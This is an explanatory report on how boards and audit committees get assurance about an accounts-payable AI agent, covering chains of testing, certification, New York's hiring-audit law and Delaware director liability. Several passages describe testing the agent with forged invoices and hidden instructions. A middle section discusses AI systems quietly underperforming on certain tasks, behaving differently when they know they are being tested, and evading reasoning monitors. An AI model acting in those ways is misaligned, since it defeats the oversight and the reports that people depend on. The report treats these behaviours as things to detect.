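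The largest body of evidence is a review of 106 experiments, *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024). On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to improve results when people were better than the AI and worsen them when the AI was better. The experiments used systems that are now old. Newer systems outperform people on more tasks, so the average reviewer today may add less than these results suggest, except where the reviewer has information the system lacks.

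In accounts payable, a clerk gains that extra knowledge by phoning the supplier about a changed bank account, but not by rereading the same invoice and purchase order.

Most of these experiments tested individuals making many quick decisions, so they are better evidence about the clerk who checks the agent's work than about the directors. An audit committee makes a few slow decisions and can ask for more evidence. But a committee often approves an agent because somebody else will check it, and in that case the directors' decision can be no better than the clerk's review.

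## Does the assurance that reaches a board describe the agent or the paperwork?

An audit committee relies on checks by others besides the clerk who reviews the accounts-payable agent's work. The developer of the underlying AI model tests it, the finance department tries out the agent, the risk team rates it, internal audit examines the controls around it, and an outside firm may certify the company's procedures. All this work may reach the directors as a single line in a committee paper. They can learn from that line how the agent behaves only if somebody tested its behaviour and every summary included the result.

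### From a test result to a one-line rating

Suppose the committee reads, "Accounts-payable agent: medium risk, controls effective, ISO certified," and everyone who contributed to that line was honest and careful.

The developer tested whether instructions hidden in documents could mislead its model and reported that it ignored 99% of them. The developer used its own documents and had no access to the company's invoices or payment system. The finance department built the agent on that model and ran it on 40 forged invoices with changed bank accounts. The agent stopped 30 and would have paid the other 10, so the department decided to require an employee to phone the supplier before the agent can pay a changed account. The department then filled in the risk team's form, which had fields for risks and controls but none for test results.

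The risk team rated the agent "medium" after reading that fraud was possible and that staff would phone suppliers. A few months later, internal auditors picked 25 payments to changed accounts, found a note of a phone call for 24 of them, and judged the control effective. An outside assessor then certified that the company manages its AI systems according to an international standard. The assessor read the agent's file, which contained the form, the rating and the auditors' report, and had no reason to run the agent.

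| Who checks | What they check | Who pays | What the next reader doesn't learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The model, on the developer's own documents | The developer | Which hidden instructions worked |
| Finance department | The agent, on 40 forged invoices | The finance department | That the agent would have paid 10 |
| Risk team | The finance department's form | The company, from management's budget | How much the rating depends on the phone calls |
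| Internal audit | Notes of 25 phone calls | The company, from a budget the audit committee approves | That one note was missing |
| Outside assessor | The company's procedures | The company | That the assessor never tested the agent |

Two of the lost numbers would have let the directors estimate how many forged invoices get paid. The agent would pay 25% of these forgeries if nobody intervened, and staff apparently skipped the phone call in 4% of cases. If the two failures are unrelated, about 1% of forged invoices get paid (0.25 × 0.04). But one missing note in a sample of 25 is also consistent with staff skipping up to about 18% of the calls, which would let more than 4% of forgeries through. A director can follow this calculation without knowing anything about AI, but cannot do it from the words "medium" and "effective". The paper could have read, "Would pay 10 of 40 forged invoices without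 a phone call; no record of the call in 1 case of 25."

Real risk teams may be less reliable than this one. EY (2025) asked senior executives to identify the right controls for five AI risks. On average, only 12% answered correctly, and chief risk officers did slightly worse, at 11%. EY sells advice on such controls, so it benefits from a low score, but it did test executives' knowledge rather than ask them to rate it.

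Other agents never reach the risk team. EY (2026) surveyed technology companies and found that 52% of department-level AI projects were running without formal approval or oversight. *AI leaders fear rapid tech deployment is encouraging staff to bypass governance* (Gonzalez, 2026) reports that 47% of AI decision-makers in another EY survey knew their organisation had bypassed its own governance process to deploy AI faster. A committee that receives thirty ratings may therefore be reading about only the agents whose owners followed the rules.

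Mistakes can also enter reports when staff use AI to prepare them. *One in Four Executives Say AI Errors Have Reached External Audiences*, from the reporting-software company Workiva, describes a 2026 survey in which 26% of executives said internal audits had found AI errors that had already reached board members or people outside the company. The survey covered 2,272 finance, risk and sustainability professionals and 367 institutional investors, according to Compare the Cloud's *A Quarter of Finance Executives Have Watched AI Errors Reach Their Boards*.

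### Policies, controls and behaviour

People use "assurance" to mean evidence that the company has a policy, that a control operates, or that the agent behaves acceptably under test. A board can't be sure how an agent behaves from the policy alone, because an agent can pay criminals despite an excellent policy or catch every forgery without one.

| What the evidence supports | In accounts payable | Where it often comes from |
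|---|---|---|
| A policy exists | The rules require a phone call before paying a changed account | ISO/IEC 42001 certification |
| A control operates | Staff made the calls in a sample of cases | Internal audit |
| The agent behaves acceptably under test | The agent refused forged invoices | AIUC-1 testing, or a test the company commissions |

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is an international standard for AI management systems. A management system consists of the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and reviews that an organisation uses to run its AI. To certify a company, an assessor reads documents, interviews staff and looks for evidence that people follow the procedures. The assessor normally returns every year and repeats the full assessment after three years.

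The certificate is good evidence that the company has policies, and some evidence that it applies them. It is weak evidence about any particular agent, because the standard doesn't specify how many forged invoices an agent may pay. The company also chooses which parts of its business the certificate covers, so directors should ask whether the finance department is included. If the certificate belongs to the agent's supplier, it covers how the supplier manages AI, not how the customer has set up the agent.

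AIUC-1 is a newer standard specifically for AI agents. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that also offers insurance for agents, launched it in 2025. Assessors review policies and controls, but testers also attack the agent, for example by trying to make it leak data or follow hidden instructions. They repeat the tests at least every three months, so they may notice when an update has changed the agent's behaviour.

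An insurer has good reason to want demanding tests because it pays when an agent fails, but it also earns more if many agents qualify, which could lead it to favor easier tests. The certificate usually belongs to the company that sells the agent. Testers may have tried a standard version that could not change suppliers' bank details, and a customer may since have given its own copy that power.

Internal auditors can provide all three kinds of evidence. They often concentrate on whether controls operate, and a control can exist on paper that nobody can use. *The AI Security Gap*, from ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security specialists, argues that a company should know who can halt an AI-enabled process, under what conditions and how quickly. Internal auditors could test this by asking the chief financial officer to stop the accounts-payable agent on an ordinary working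 day and timing how long it takes.

Testing an agent with forged invoices would also be a natural extension of internal auditors' work on fraud. In a survey by the IIA and the audit-software company AuditBoard, 65% of audit leaders named fabricated invoices or financial documents among the main threats from AI-enabled fraud, and 38% were testing or strengthening their fraud prevention and detection.

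### How many companies test what their policies achieve

Policies are now common at large companies. EY (2026) surveyed 202 senior AI executives at US public companies with annual revenue of at least $1 billion, and its press release concluded that companies were deploying autonomous systems faster than they were developing controls. *EY AI Risk & Governance Survey* (Neely, 2026) reports that 98% had a formal AI governance policy, but 26% admitted they could not detect unauthorised agents in their own systems. ISACA found a formal, comprehensive policy at only 38% of organisations, up from 28% in 2025. The gap between 98% and 38% probably reflects both the size of the companies EY surveyed and ISACA's requirement that a policy be "comprehensive".

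*AI in the Audit Room* (Klokner, 2026) reports that far more organisations have a policy than test whether it works. When internal audit finds errors, the AI's output has often already reached the board, a regulator or the public.

Evidence about controls is less reassuring. EY and the research firm Oxford Economics surveyed 1,754 senior business and government leaders about their AI agents. EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* (2026) reports that agents could start financial transactions at 21% of the leaders' organisations, but only 6% of organisations could monitor most or all of their agents, detect problems and recover from them. In the past year, 99% of respondents had dealt with at least one agent problem or near miss, though the survey did not measure how serious these were.

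In the same survey, 65% said they could halt an agent or revoke its access immediately. That is hard to reconcile with an ISACA poll of European IT and security professionals, most of whom could not say how quickly their organisation could halt an AI system in a crisis. The two groups work for different organisations, so both results may be right. But the senior leaders a committee hears from may also believe their organisation can halt an agent immediately when nobody has tested whether it can.

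Loupe (2026), in *AI Use Has Reached 90% in Internal Audit. Is Assurance Keeping Up?*, reports that 77% of internal audit functions include AI assessments in their audit plans. The 90% in the title is the share of auditors who use AI in their own work. That is a different measure, as is the 93% that the research firm Gartner (2026) found in a webinar poll. An auditor who uses a chatbot to summarise documents has not necessarily examined the accounts-payable agent.

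An assessment in the audit plan could be a test with 300 forged invoices or a check that the AI register is up to date. Auditors' own confidence suggests that many would struggle with the invoice test. In an AuditBoard survey (Security Informed, 2025), only 28% of the leading internal audit teams ("pioneers") were confident that they could audit AI risks effectively. That was in November 2025, and some teams will have learned a lot since then.

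A committee will learn little by just asking whether the company is ready for an AI audit. In *74% of Enterprises Say They Are Audit-Ready for AI*, O'Bannon (2026) reports that only 27% actually were. In Grant Thornton's *2026 AI Impact Survey Report* (2026), which covered 950 senior leaders, 78% lacked strong confidence that they could pass an independent audit of their AI governance within 90 days. People are apparently less willing to call their company ready when the question specifies an independent auditor and a deadline.

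Boards are partly to blame for weak evidence, because managers have little reason to supply evidence that boards haven't requested. Grant Thornton, an accounting firm that would gain from more auditing, found that three in four boards had approved major AI investments, but only 52% had set clear expectations for AI governance.

Some evidence suggests that assurance can change what companies do. Neely reports that in EY's survey of 202 decision-makers, 92% of organisations that put deployments through a formal assurance review found problems, and that the reviews changed deployment decisions. This is the strongest survey evidence against the view, implied by Power's theory, that such checks mainly produce comfort. But EY sells assurance, and a reviewer can find minor problems in almost anything. Neely suggests asking when a review last changed a deployment decision, which is harder to answer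 by citing minor problems.

Among organisations in the survey that had seen an agent take an incorrect action, 77% of those with the full set of controls said they had prevented every such action from taking effect, compared with 62% of the others. Only about 105 of the 1,754 leaders surveyed (6%) came from organisations with the full set, and those organisations may have been more careful to begin with. They were also more willing to let agents handle financial transactions without prior human approval (54%, compared with 33% of the others). If better controls cut the losses per payment by a third, but the company then lets its agents make 50% more payments, total losses stay the same.

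### New York City's audits of hiring software

New York City has already tried making companies pay for independent AI audits. Its Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, covers software that helps employers decide whom to hire or promote. Employers must have an independent auditor check the software for racial and gender bias every year. They must also publish the results and tell job applicants that they use the software.

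The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If the software selects 40 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75. American employers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. The audit measures what the software does, which someone assessing the employer's policies might never examine.

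*Null Compliance* (2024) reports that 155 students checked 391 employers for evidence of compliance in the law's first months and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a similarly low count of 19 published audits in the first six months.

Nobody could tell how many of the other employers were breaking the law, which applies only if software "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement. Employers decide for themselves whether theirs does, and two that use the same program could reach different conclusions because one gives its scores more weight. An employer without a published audit might not use such software, might consider its use exempt, might never have heard of the law, or might have seen its audit results and kept them private. The researchers called this "null compliance" because outsiders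 could confirm that an employer had complied but not that it had failed to.

Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. The software may have been fair, but the same pattern would appear if employers with poor results didn't publish them. Suppose 100 employers commission audits and 40 get a ratio below 0.8. If those 40 publish nothing and 20 of the others publish, the public sees 20 good audits and no bad ones.

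Employers also had a financial reason to stay silent. The researchers put the maximum fine at $547,500 a year, while a discrimination lawsuit could cost much more, and a published audit could help plaintiffs. Yet the law doesn't forbid software with a low ratio, so an employer could publish a result of 0.5 and comply with Local Law 144, although it might still be breaking other laws.

Auditors also had trouble getting evidence. Most employers lease their hiring software, and neither they nor their auditors usually have direct access to the supplier's system or training data. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules left auditors to work out how to access the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino's auditing firm, Eticas, had problems with data reliability and the choice of metrics when it built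 a tool to automate the audits (*What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, 2025).

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, published a review of the city's enforcement of the law between July 2023 and June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the review called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the city's handling of complaints and its inaccurate compliance checks. The city had identified one problem among 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations, according to AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 statistics*. The city struggled most to spot violations when employers disclosed nothing, according to the Comptroller's newsletter, which the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits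 Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the city agreed to improve.

An audit committee can avoid several of these problems. It can have internal audit, not the finance department, decide which software counts as an agent. It can set a pass mark before the test, such as at most one forged invoice in a hundred, and require every result to reach the committee, pass or fail. The company can also make access for testers a condition of buying the agent, which is much easier before it signs the contract. Since the Comptroller's staff found many more problems than the city did in the same companies, the committee might have a second team repeat some of the first team's checks.

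### Why good test results can mislead

Even if every result reaches the committee, a test covers only some of what an agent might do. If an agent stops all 300 forgeries in a test, the committee can be fairly confident only that it would pay no more than about 1% of such forgeries. For a test with *n* forgeries, the limit is about 3/*n*. If criminals sent 50 forgeries a month, an agent at the 1% limit would pay about one every two months. The calculation also assumes that criminals' forgeries resemble the testers', but criminals can keep trying new kinds.

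The people who run such tests seem to know the tests' limits. Oriserve's *573 Enterprise Leaders, Five Tech Layers, One Verdict* describes a June 2026 survey by VentureBeat, a technology publication. Of 573 technical leaders, 66% already allowed AI systems to go live without human review or were working towards it, but only 5% fully trusted the automated tests behind those decisions. Sensible engineers might never fully trust such tests, but the committee should still hear about their doubts, which a rating of "medium" conceals.

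An AI system may also perform differently depending on what it takes the task to be. If an agent did worse work on one kind of task without saying so, someone who saw only its low score might conclude that the tasks were hard. Giving the agent equally hard tasks with a different description would reveal the gap in performance.

The same method would be useful in accounts payable. A tester could run the same 200 invoices through the agent twice, once labelled as a test and once mixed in with the day's ordinary work, and block the payments both times. If the agent made more mistakes when the invoices were mixed in, the committee would know not to rely on the score from the labelled test.

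Companies often expect monitoring to catch what testing missed. Some monitors read the reasoning a model writes down as it works, but this reveals little if the model doesn't write out its reasoning or omits what led to the action. A monitor that sees only the agent's actions may miss a harmful one that looks routine, such as paying a well-forged invoice.

The accounts-payable agent is relatively easy to monitor because the company can compare payments with its bank statements and ask suppliers whether the money arrived. Neither check depends on the agent's account of its own reasoning. An agent that writes software or negotiates contracts produces fewer results that an outsider can check this easily, so a committee should put less trust in monitoring of that agent.

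### What independence adds

Independence matters most when the person who finds a problem would otherwise have to report it to somebody who wants the project to go ahead. Mabatho Sedikela, a company director who spoke at the South African internal auditors' conference in November 2026, said boards receive plenty of reporting but need a "robust and independent line of sight". IIA SA's *AI, climate risks highlight need for stronger independent assurance in 2027* (2026) reports Sedikela's view that internal audit should question management's assumptions and that boards must let it raise uncomfortable questions.

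Asking internal audit to do too much can weaken its independence. *Rising reliance on internal auditors spooks regulators and industry* (Xiao, 2026) reports that risk managers at American banks worry about this because regulators are relying on internal auditors for work that government supervisors used to do. Auditors' independence could also weaken if they help the finance department design the telephone check and later have to judge whether it works.

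An independent assessor also needs access. New York barred auditors from having a financial stake in the employer or the outcome, but many of them could not examine the system they were auditing. AI developers have recently begun to let outsiders see much more. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, would have access similar to that of Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

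OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the organisations to delay publication.

Evaluators who work inside a developer can look for problems that a customer would almost certainly miss, such as a model that does worse work on certain tasks without reporting it. They can also compare what the developer publishes with what its staff know. This strengthens the beginning of the chain, where the accounts-payable committee would otherwise have to rely on the developer's own claims.

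Anthropic compared METR's role to that of resident bank examiners, who work inside large banks. But examiners are government officials with legal powers, and a bank cannot send them away. METR is at Anthropic by agreement. A developer that dislikes an evaluator's findings might narrow the agreement or decline to renew it, and an evaluator who wants to keep the access might soften a criticism. Published reports will make it easier to judge whether this is happening, especially if they state what the developer redacted and which requests for access it refused.

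In July 2026, Illinois adopted the first US state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, the companies that build the most advanced AI models, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits start in 2028. Only a few companies build such models, so a missing audit should be much easier to notice than it was among New York's employers.

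If these audits mainly check whether a developer followed its own safety procedures, customers will learn more about the developer's controls than about its models. A developer could pass by following a procedure that misses important faults.

None of these outsiders will test how the agent handles forged invoices in the company's own payment system, so the audit committee would have to commission that test itself. It could choose the tester, agree on the pass mark and receive the results directly. The finance department could add a reply but not edit the results.

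## Does personal liability make directors look harder?

An audit committee that commissions its own test of the accounts-payable agent spends money and may delay a project that management wants. Directors might be more willing to insist on the test if they could lose their own money when the agent fails. Their personal liability depends on where the company is incorporated. Most large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, whose courts have developed detailed rules on when directors must pay for a bad decision or poor oversight.

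### When an approval is too uninformed to protect directors

Delaware judges start from the business judgment rule, a presumption that directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed that their decision served the company. Unless a shareholder can rebut this presumption, the court will not ask whether the decision was wise. In *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* (2026), Judge Morgan Zurn quoted an earlier ruling that the presumption of good faith and reasonable care holds "even if their actions turn out poorly in hindsight". A committee that studied the proposal for the accounts-payable agent would be protected even if the agent proved a poor choice.

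The best-known case in which directors lost this protection is *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), over the sale of Trans Union, a railcar-leasing company. The chief executive, Jerome Van Gorkom, spent twenty minutes describing the deal to the board. The directors approved it after about two hours, without reading the merger agreement or seeing any written study of the company's value. They did not know that Van Gorkom had suggested the price himself. The price was well above the shares' market price, and the directors were experienced businesspeople, but the Delaware Supreme Court found them grossly negligent because they had not informed themselves.

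Despite that ruling, if a committee carelessly approved an AI agent after a twenty-minute presentation, shareholders at most large companies could not make the directors pay damages, even though the committee would have breached its duty of care. These companies have a charter provision, allowed by the Delaware legislature since 1986, that waives damages for such breaches. The waiver covers even gross negligence, but not bad faith or disloyalty.

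Section 141(e) of Delaware's corporation law also protects directors who rely in good faith on the company's records, its officers' reports or the advice of experts. Directors must reasonably believe the matter is within an expert's competence, and the company must have chosen the expert with reasonable care. The Trans Union directors could not use this defence because Van Gorkom had not read the agreement he was recommending. The court wrote that a report must deserve "good faith, not blind, reliance".

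The audit committee could safely rely on the chief financial officer for the cost of processing an invoice, but the officer may not be competent to say how an AI model will treat a forged invoice. The committee would be better protected if it had chosen an independent specialist with some care, much as Goldman suggested novices should. But section 141(e) does not require anyone to test the agent, so an honest committee could rely on a specialist who had only read the supplier's documents.

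### The duty to monitor

A committee approves an agent at one meeting, but the agent may run for years. Delaware's rules on directors' oversight during that time come from *In re Caremark* (1996), a case about a healthcare company that paid about $250 million over allegations that it had illegally paid doctors for referring patients. Chancellor William Allen wrote that directors must try in good faith to ensure that information about legal compliance reaches them. He also called a claim that directors failed to do this "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff, as quoted in *2024 Caremark Developments* from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance.

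In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the Delaware Supreme Court confirmed that directors can be liable if they completely fail to set up a reporting system, or if they set one up and then consciously fail to monitor it. Either failure is a form of disloyalty, so a company's charter cannot waive the damages. But the shareholder has to show bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they were not doing their job.

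Most claims fail before anybody testifies. Because the harm was done to the company, the board would normally decide whether to sue. A shareholder who sues on the company's behalf (a derivative suit) usually has to show that at least half of the directors could not decide impartially. One way is to show that those directors would probably be liable themselves.

*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) made this easier. It concerned Blue Bell Creameries, whose ice cream caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. According to the complaint, the board had no committee for food safety, no regular schedule for discussing it, and no rule requiring management to report safety problems. The Delaware Supreme Court let the case proceed. Bloomberg Law's *Blue Bell Trial Is Landmark Test for Corporate Liability* (2026) calls the decision a landmark that helped later claims survive early dismissal.

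Zurn applied *Marchand* to Boeing in 2021, after two crashes of its 737 MAX had killed 346 people. When deciding whether to dismiss a case, a judge takes the complaint's detailed allegations as true. The complaint alleged that no board committee was directly responsible for aeroplane safety, that the audit committee dealt mainly with financial risks, and that the board did not discuss safety regularly. It also alleged that management had no set procedure for reporting safety problems to the directors and sent them only occasional reports, at its own discretion and mostly with good news. Zurn allowed the claim against the directors to go ahead, and the parties settled for $237.5 million.

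A board could make all of these mistakes with AI agents by approving thirty of them, giving no committee responsibility for them, and hearing about them only when the finance department had savings to announce. *Delaware Court Denies Dismissal Of Caremark Oversight Claims In Teligent Case* (Bonadurer, 2026) discusses a September 2025 ruling relevant to the last mistake. The court held that a system falls short of the legal minimum if managers decide whether and when to report on compliance. The mandate for the accounts-payable agent should therefore list events that management must report, such as two payments to wrong accounts in a week.

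### Business risks and legal duties

Courts demand much less of directors when a company has managed a business risk badly without breaking the law. Two cybersecurity cases show how much directors can get wrong without being liable.

Marriott bought the hotel group Starwood in 2016 and discovered two years later that hackers had been inside Starwood's reservation system since before the purchase. The directors had received reports of weaknesses in Starwood's security, along with management's plans to fix them. The Delaware court dismissed the claim against them in 2021, reasoning that an attempt to fix a problem generally isn't bad faith just because it fails.

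SolarWinds, a software company, unknowingly sent its customers updates in which hackers had hidden malicious code. According to the complaint, the full board had not discussed cybersecurity for about two years before the attack became public. The judge thought the reporting between the board and its committees was poor, but dismissed the claim in 2022 because the directors had made committees responsible for cybersecurity and had not acted in bad faith. As Zurn notes, the judge also wrote that no Delaware case had imposed oversight liability solely for failing to monitor a business risk. He could imagine it happening only in an "extreme hypothetical."

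The SolarWinds ruling is especially relevant to accounts payable. Where no law sets a standard, it treats how much a company does to prevent crimes against itself as a business decision. If an agent pays a fraudster, the company is the victim, so directors who approved the agent in good faith would almost certainly not have to repay the loss.

Directors would be at greater risk of liability if the agent broke the law, for example by paying a supplier that is under US sanctions. Suppose internal audit reports such payments in March and again in June, and the committee leaves the agent running without asking for any changes. A shareholder could argue that the directors knowingly let the company break the law. If the committee had ordered better screening and the screening had failed, the Marriott ruling would probably protect the directors.

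Business and legal problems sometimes overlap because American securities law requires listed companies to keep accurate books and adequate internal accounting controls. In 2018, the SEC published an investigation of nine companies that had lost nearly $100 million to fraudulent emails, some from people who posed as suppliers and changed the bank details. The SEC took no action against the companies but warned others to consider such fraud when designing their controls. An agent that repeatedly paid forged invoices could therefore create a legal problem as well as a business one.

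In *Brewer v. Turner*, the court let most of the oversight claims against the directors and officers of Regions Bank and its parent company proceed, which shows that judges take legal duties more seriously. The bank had paid a $50 million penalty and about $141 million to customers in a settlement with a federal regulator over overdraft fees, according to Mondaq's *Delaware Court of Chancery Sustains Caremark Claims in Shareholder Derivative Action*.

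This distinction gives directors odd priorities. If a fault in the agent's sanctions screening would cost the company $100,000 and a fault in its fraud checks would cost $5 million, a director worried only about liability would still ask about the screening.

### Lawsuits about AI

As of mid-May 2026, no Delaware court had ruled on a claim that directors failed to oversee the risks of AI (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims*, 2026). The closest case involved a telecommunications company whose parent allegedly planned to pool customers' data to train AI. The court dismissed it because the shareholder had not shown that the board was unable to decide impartially whether to sue (Law360, *Delaware Vice Chancellor Shareholder Does Not Show Presuit Demand Was Futile*, 2024).

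Shareholders have since filed claims in federal courts elsewhere. In April 2026, one sued Adobe's directors and officers, alleging that they had knowingly let the company train AI models on pirated books. The D&O Diary's *AI-Related IP Litigation Triggers Follow-On D&O Lawsuit* (2026) quotes the complaint's accusation of "bad faith and a violation of positive law", meaning law made by legislatures and regulators. Judges are least forgiving when directors are accused of knowingly breaking such laws.

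A similar suit against Microsoft's directors and officers followed in June. According to The D&O Diary's *New Microsoft Derivative Lawsuit, Silent AI and D&O Exposure* (2026), the complaint alleges that the board "received regular reports and approved the key decisions" on AI strategy. The shareholder is using the board's approval against it, so a director who approves an agent without understanding it may have trouble claiming later to have known nothing about the project.

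Both suits concern how companies trained AI models, not how an agent behaved after a board approved it. A shareholder suing over the accounts-payable agent would have to identify a legal duty that the agent's actions had breached and show that the directors knew.

### What changed at Boeing

Boeing is an unusual case where we can see what happened after directors faced a serious claim. Under the settlement that followed the 2021 ruling, the company created an Aerospace Safety Committee of independent directors and promised that at least three directors would have knowledge of aviation, engineering or product safety. The committee met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024, and the full board discussed aeroplane safety at every meeting, according to Zurn.

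In January 2024, a panel called a door plug blew off a Boeing jet at about 15,000 feet. Workers had removed four bolts to repair some rivets and had not put them back. They had not recorded the removal and had skipped the quality inspection. Regulators later alleged that Boeing or its supplier had not complied with requirements in 97 instances.

Shareholders sued again, with 95 pages of allegations drawn from board and committee reports. They argued that the reports contained dozens of red flags, such as an inexperienced workforce, defective parts and poor record-keeping. Zurn dismissed the case in August 2026. Many of the warnings concerned general business risks, and others had nothing to do with the missing bolts. She feared the shareholders' theory would turn thorough reporting "from a best practice into evidence of disloyalty".

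One of those reports is a useful example for a committee overseeing AI agents. Boeing employees were certifying manufacturing steps incorrectly. In 2023, directors read that the problem had stayed steady since 2021 and that efforts to fix it had "not yet show[n] meaningful improvement". The report also described extra training, better communication and more work on the causes. Zurn concluded that management was working on the risk and had not presented the board with a violation that required it to step in.

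A committee might likewise read every quarter that the accounts-payable agent still pays 2% of forged invoices and that the finance department has improved its instructions. The directors would be well protected from liability because somebody is always working on the problem. But the company would be better off if the committee set a deadline for lowering the rate and stopped the agent if the rate didn't fall in time.

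Boeing's directors clearly spent more time on safety after 2021. It is uncertain how much of that was due to fear of liability, because the Justice Department and the aviation regulator had also demanded changes, and 346 deaths would have made most boards more careful anyway. The missing bolts show that more oversight did not prevent every serious failure, but nobody can count the accidents it may have prevented.

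### Asking questions and recording them

Lawyers who comment on these cases often advise directors to keep good records. After the second Boeing ruling, Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026) recommended assigning responsibility for critical risks, having a process for escalating them, and recording the board's engagement as it happens. After the first ruling, CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Weil Gotshal Discusses Boeing Decision and Board Oversight of Product Safety Risks* (2021) had suggested that, for litigation, documenting safety oversight was perhaps even more important than the oversight itself.

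This advice follows from how shareholders gather evidence. Section 220 of Delaware's corporation law lets them inspect certain company records before they sue. Regions produced nearly 20,000 pages under it. In 2025, the legislature narrowed this right mainly to formal documents such as minutes and board papers. A probing conversation therefore does little to protect a director if the minutes don't record it.

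This could distort directors' incentives. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of causing a disaster, and a director with no record of having asked about it then has a 10% chance of paying $1 million. Thorough questioning would halve the chance of a disaster, while good minutes would cut the director's chance of having to pay to 1%.

| What the director does | Chance of a disaster | Chance of paying after a disaster | Expected personal cost |
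|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% | 10% | $10,000 |
| Asks routine questions and records them | 10% | 1% | $1,000 |
| Asks thorough questions but records nothing | 5% | 10% | $5,000 |
| Asks thorough questions and records them | 5% | 1% | $500 |

Personal liability gives a director a strong reason to keep minutes but very little reason to investigate. Once a director has recorded some routine questions, asking thorough ones saves the director only another $500. Those thorough questions would be worth $250,000 to the company if a disaster would cost it $5 million.

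The result would be different if only thorough questions produced convincing minutes. Doing the job properly would then save the director $9,500. A judge might notice, for example, that nobody on the committee asked how many of the 5,000 test invoices were forged. But the judge in an oversight case looks for bad faith, and a director who sincerely asks a poor question isn't acting in bad faith.

Learning more can also increase a director's risk of liability. In the Teligent case, regulators' warning letters had reached the board, but the court dismissed the claim that directors had ignored red flags. According to Bonadurer, the allegations suggested that the board had not been fully told how significant the warnings were. The directors still faced the claim that they lacked a proper reporting system. If a board has such a system, ignoring a warning it understood carries more legal risk than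 failing to act on one it never understood, so a cautious director might prefer not to ask for a test whose result would force a decision.

Directors also seldom pay out of their own pockets. Insurers funded Boeing's $237.5 million settlement, and Bloomberg Law's *Why Blue Bell Went to Trial Without D&O Coverage* (2026) says insurers have paid to settle oversight claims at many other companies. Some insurers have written exclusions for AI-related claims, but according to the D&O Diary, they probably can't impose them yet because companies can easily find cover elsewhere. If such exclusions became common, approving an agent could put directors at greater personal risk, though some might respond by refusing useful agents instead of testing them.

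Oversight claims still rarely go to trial. A post on CLS Blue Sky Blog describes an $8 billion claim against directors and officers of Meta that went to trial in July 2025. It was perhaps the first trial of an oversight claim involving a director of a public company, and the parties settled on the second day. The Blue Bell case finally reached trial in 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026) reports that directors' testimony about the company's reporting system caused surprise in court, but it describes a win for the directors as highly probable and proving bad faith as "seemingly insurmountable" for the moment.

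Most directors will never pay damages over an AI agent. A lawsuit can still put them through years of depositions and embarrassing headlines, which may deter them more than the threat of damages.

### Whether signing a certificate changes behaviour

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act made executives more personally responsible for their company's financial reports. Since 2002, the chief executive and chief financial officer of an American listed company have had to certify that, to their knowledge, each report contains no material falsehood, and that they have evaluated the company's controls and told the audit committee about significant weaknesses. An executive who wilfully certifies a false report can go to prison for up to 20 years.

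Companies reported more cautiously after certification began. Lobo and Zhou (2006), in *Did Conservatism in Financial Reporting Increase after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act?*, compared companies' accounts from before and after, and found that managers made fewer accounting choices that raised profits and recognised losses more readily.

In *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods*, Cohen, Dey and Lys (2008) found that after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, managers relied less on accounting adjustments to reach their profit targets and more on changes to the business, such as cutting research spending or offering discounts to bring sales forward. These methods are harder for an auditor to challenge and can cost the company more.

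Neither study isolates the effect of the signature, because the Act also strengthened audit committees and created a new regulator for auditors, and the collapse of Enron and its audit firm had frightened executives. Investors seem to have learned little from the first certificates. In the summer of 2002, the SEC ordered executives at 947 large companies to certify their recent reports under oath. *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?* (Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem, 2007) found no sign that the market treated the certificates as news.

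If the chief financial officer had to certify each quarter that the accounts-payable agent had paid fewer than one forged invoice in a hundred, the finance department would probably test the agent more often. But the department might also set the agent to reject anything unusual, so the certificate should cover wrongful rejections and late payments too.

One advantage of a certificate from the chief financial officer over directors' liability is that it places responsibility on someone who can order a test and change the agent the same day. The committee can then ask to see the test results behind the certificate.

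### The British declaration on controls

Under Provision 29 of the UK Corporate Governance Code, a board reviews the company's material controls at least once a year and declares in the annual report whether they were effective on the balance sheet date. The board also describes any controls that were not working and what the company is doing about them. The provision applies to financial years beginning on or after 1 January 2026, so companies whose financial year ends in December will publish their first declarations in early 2027.

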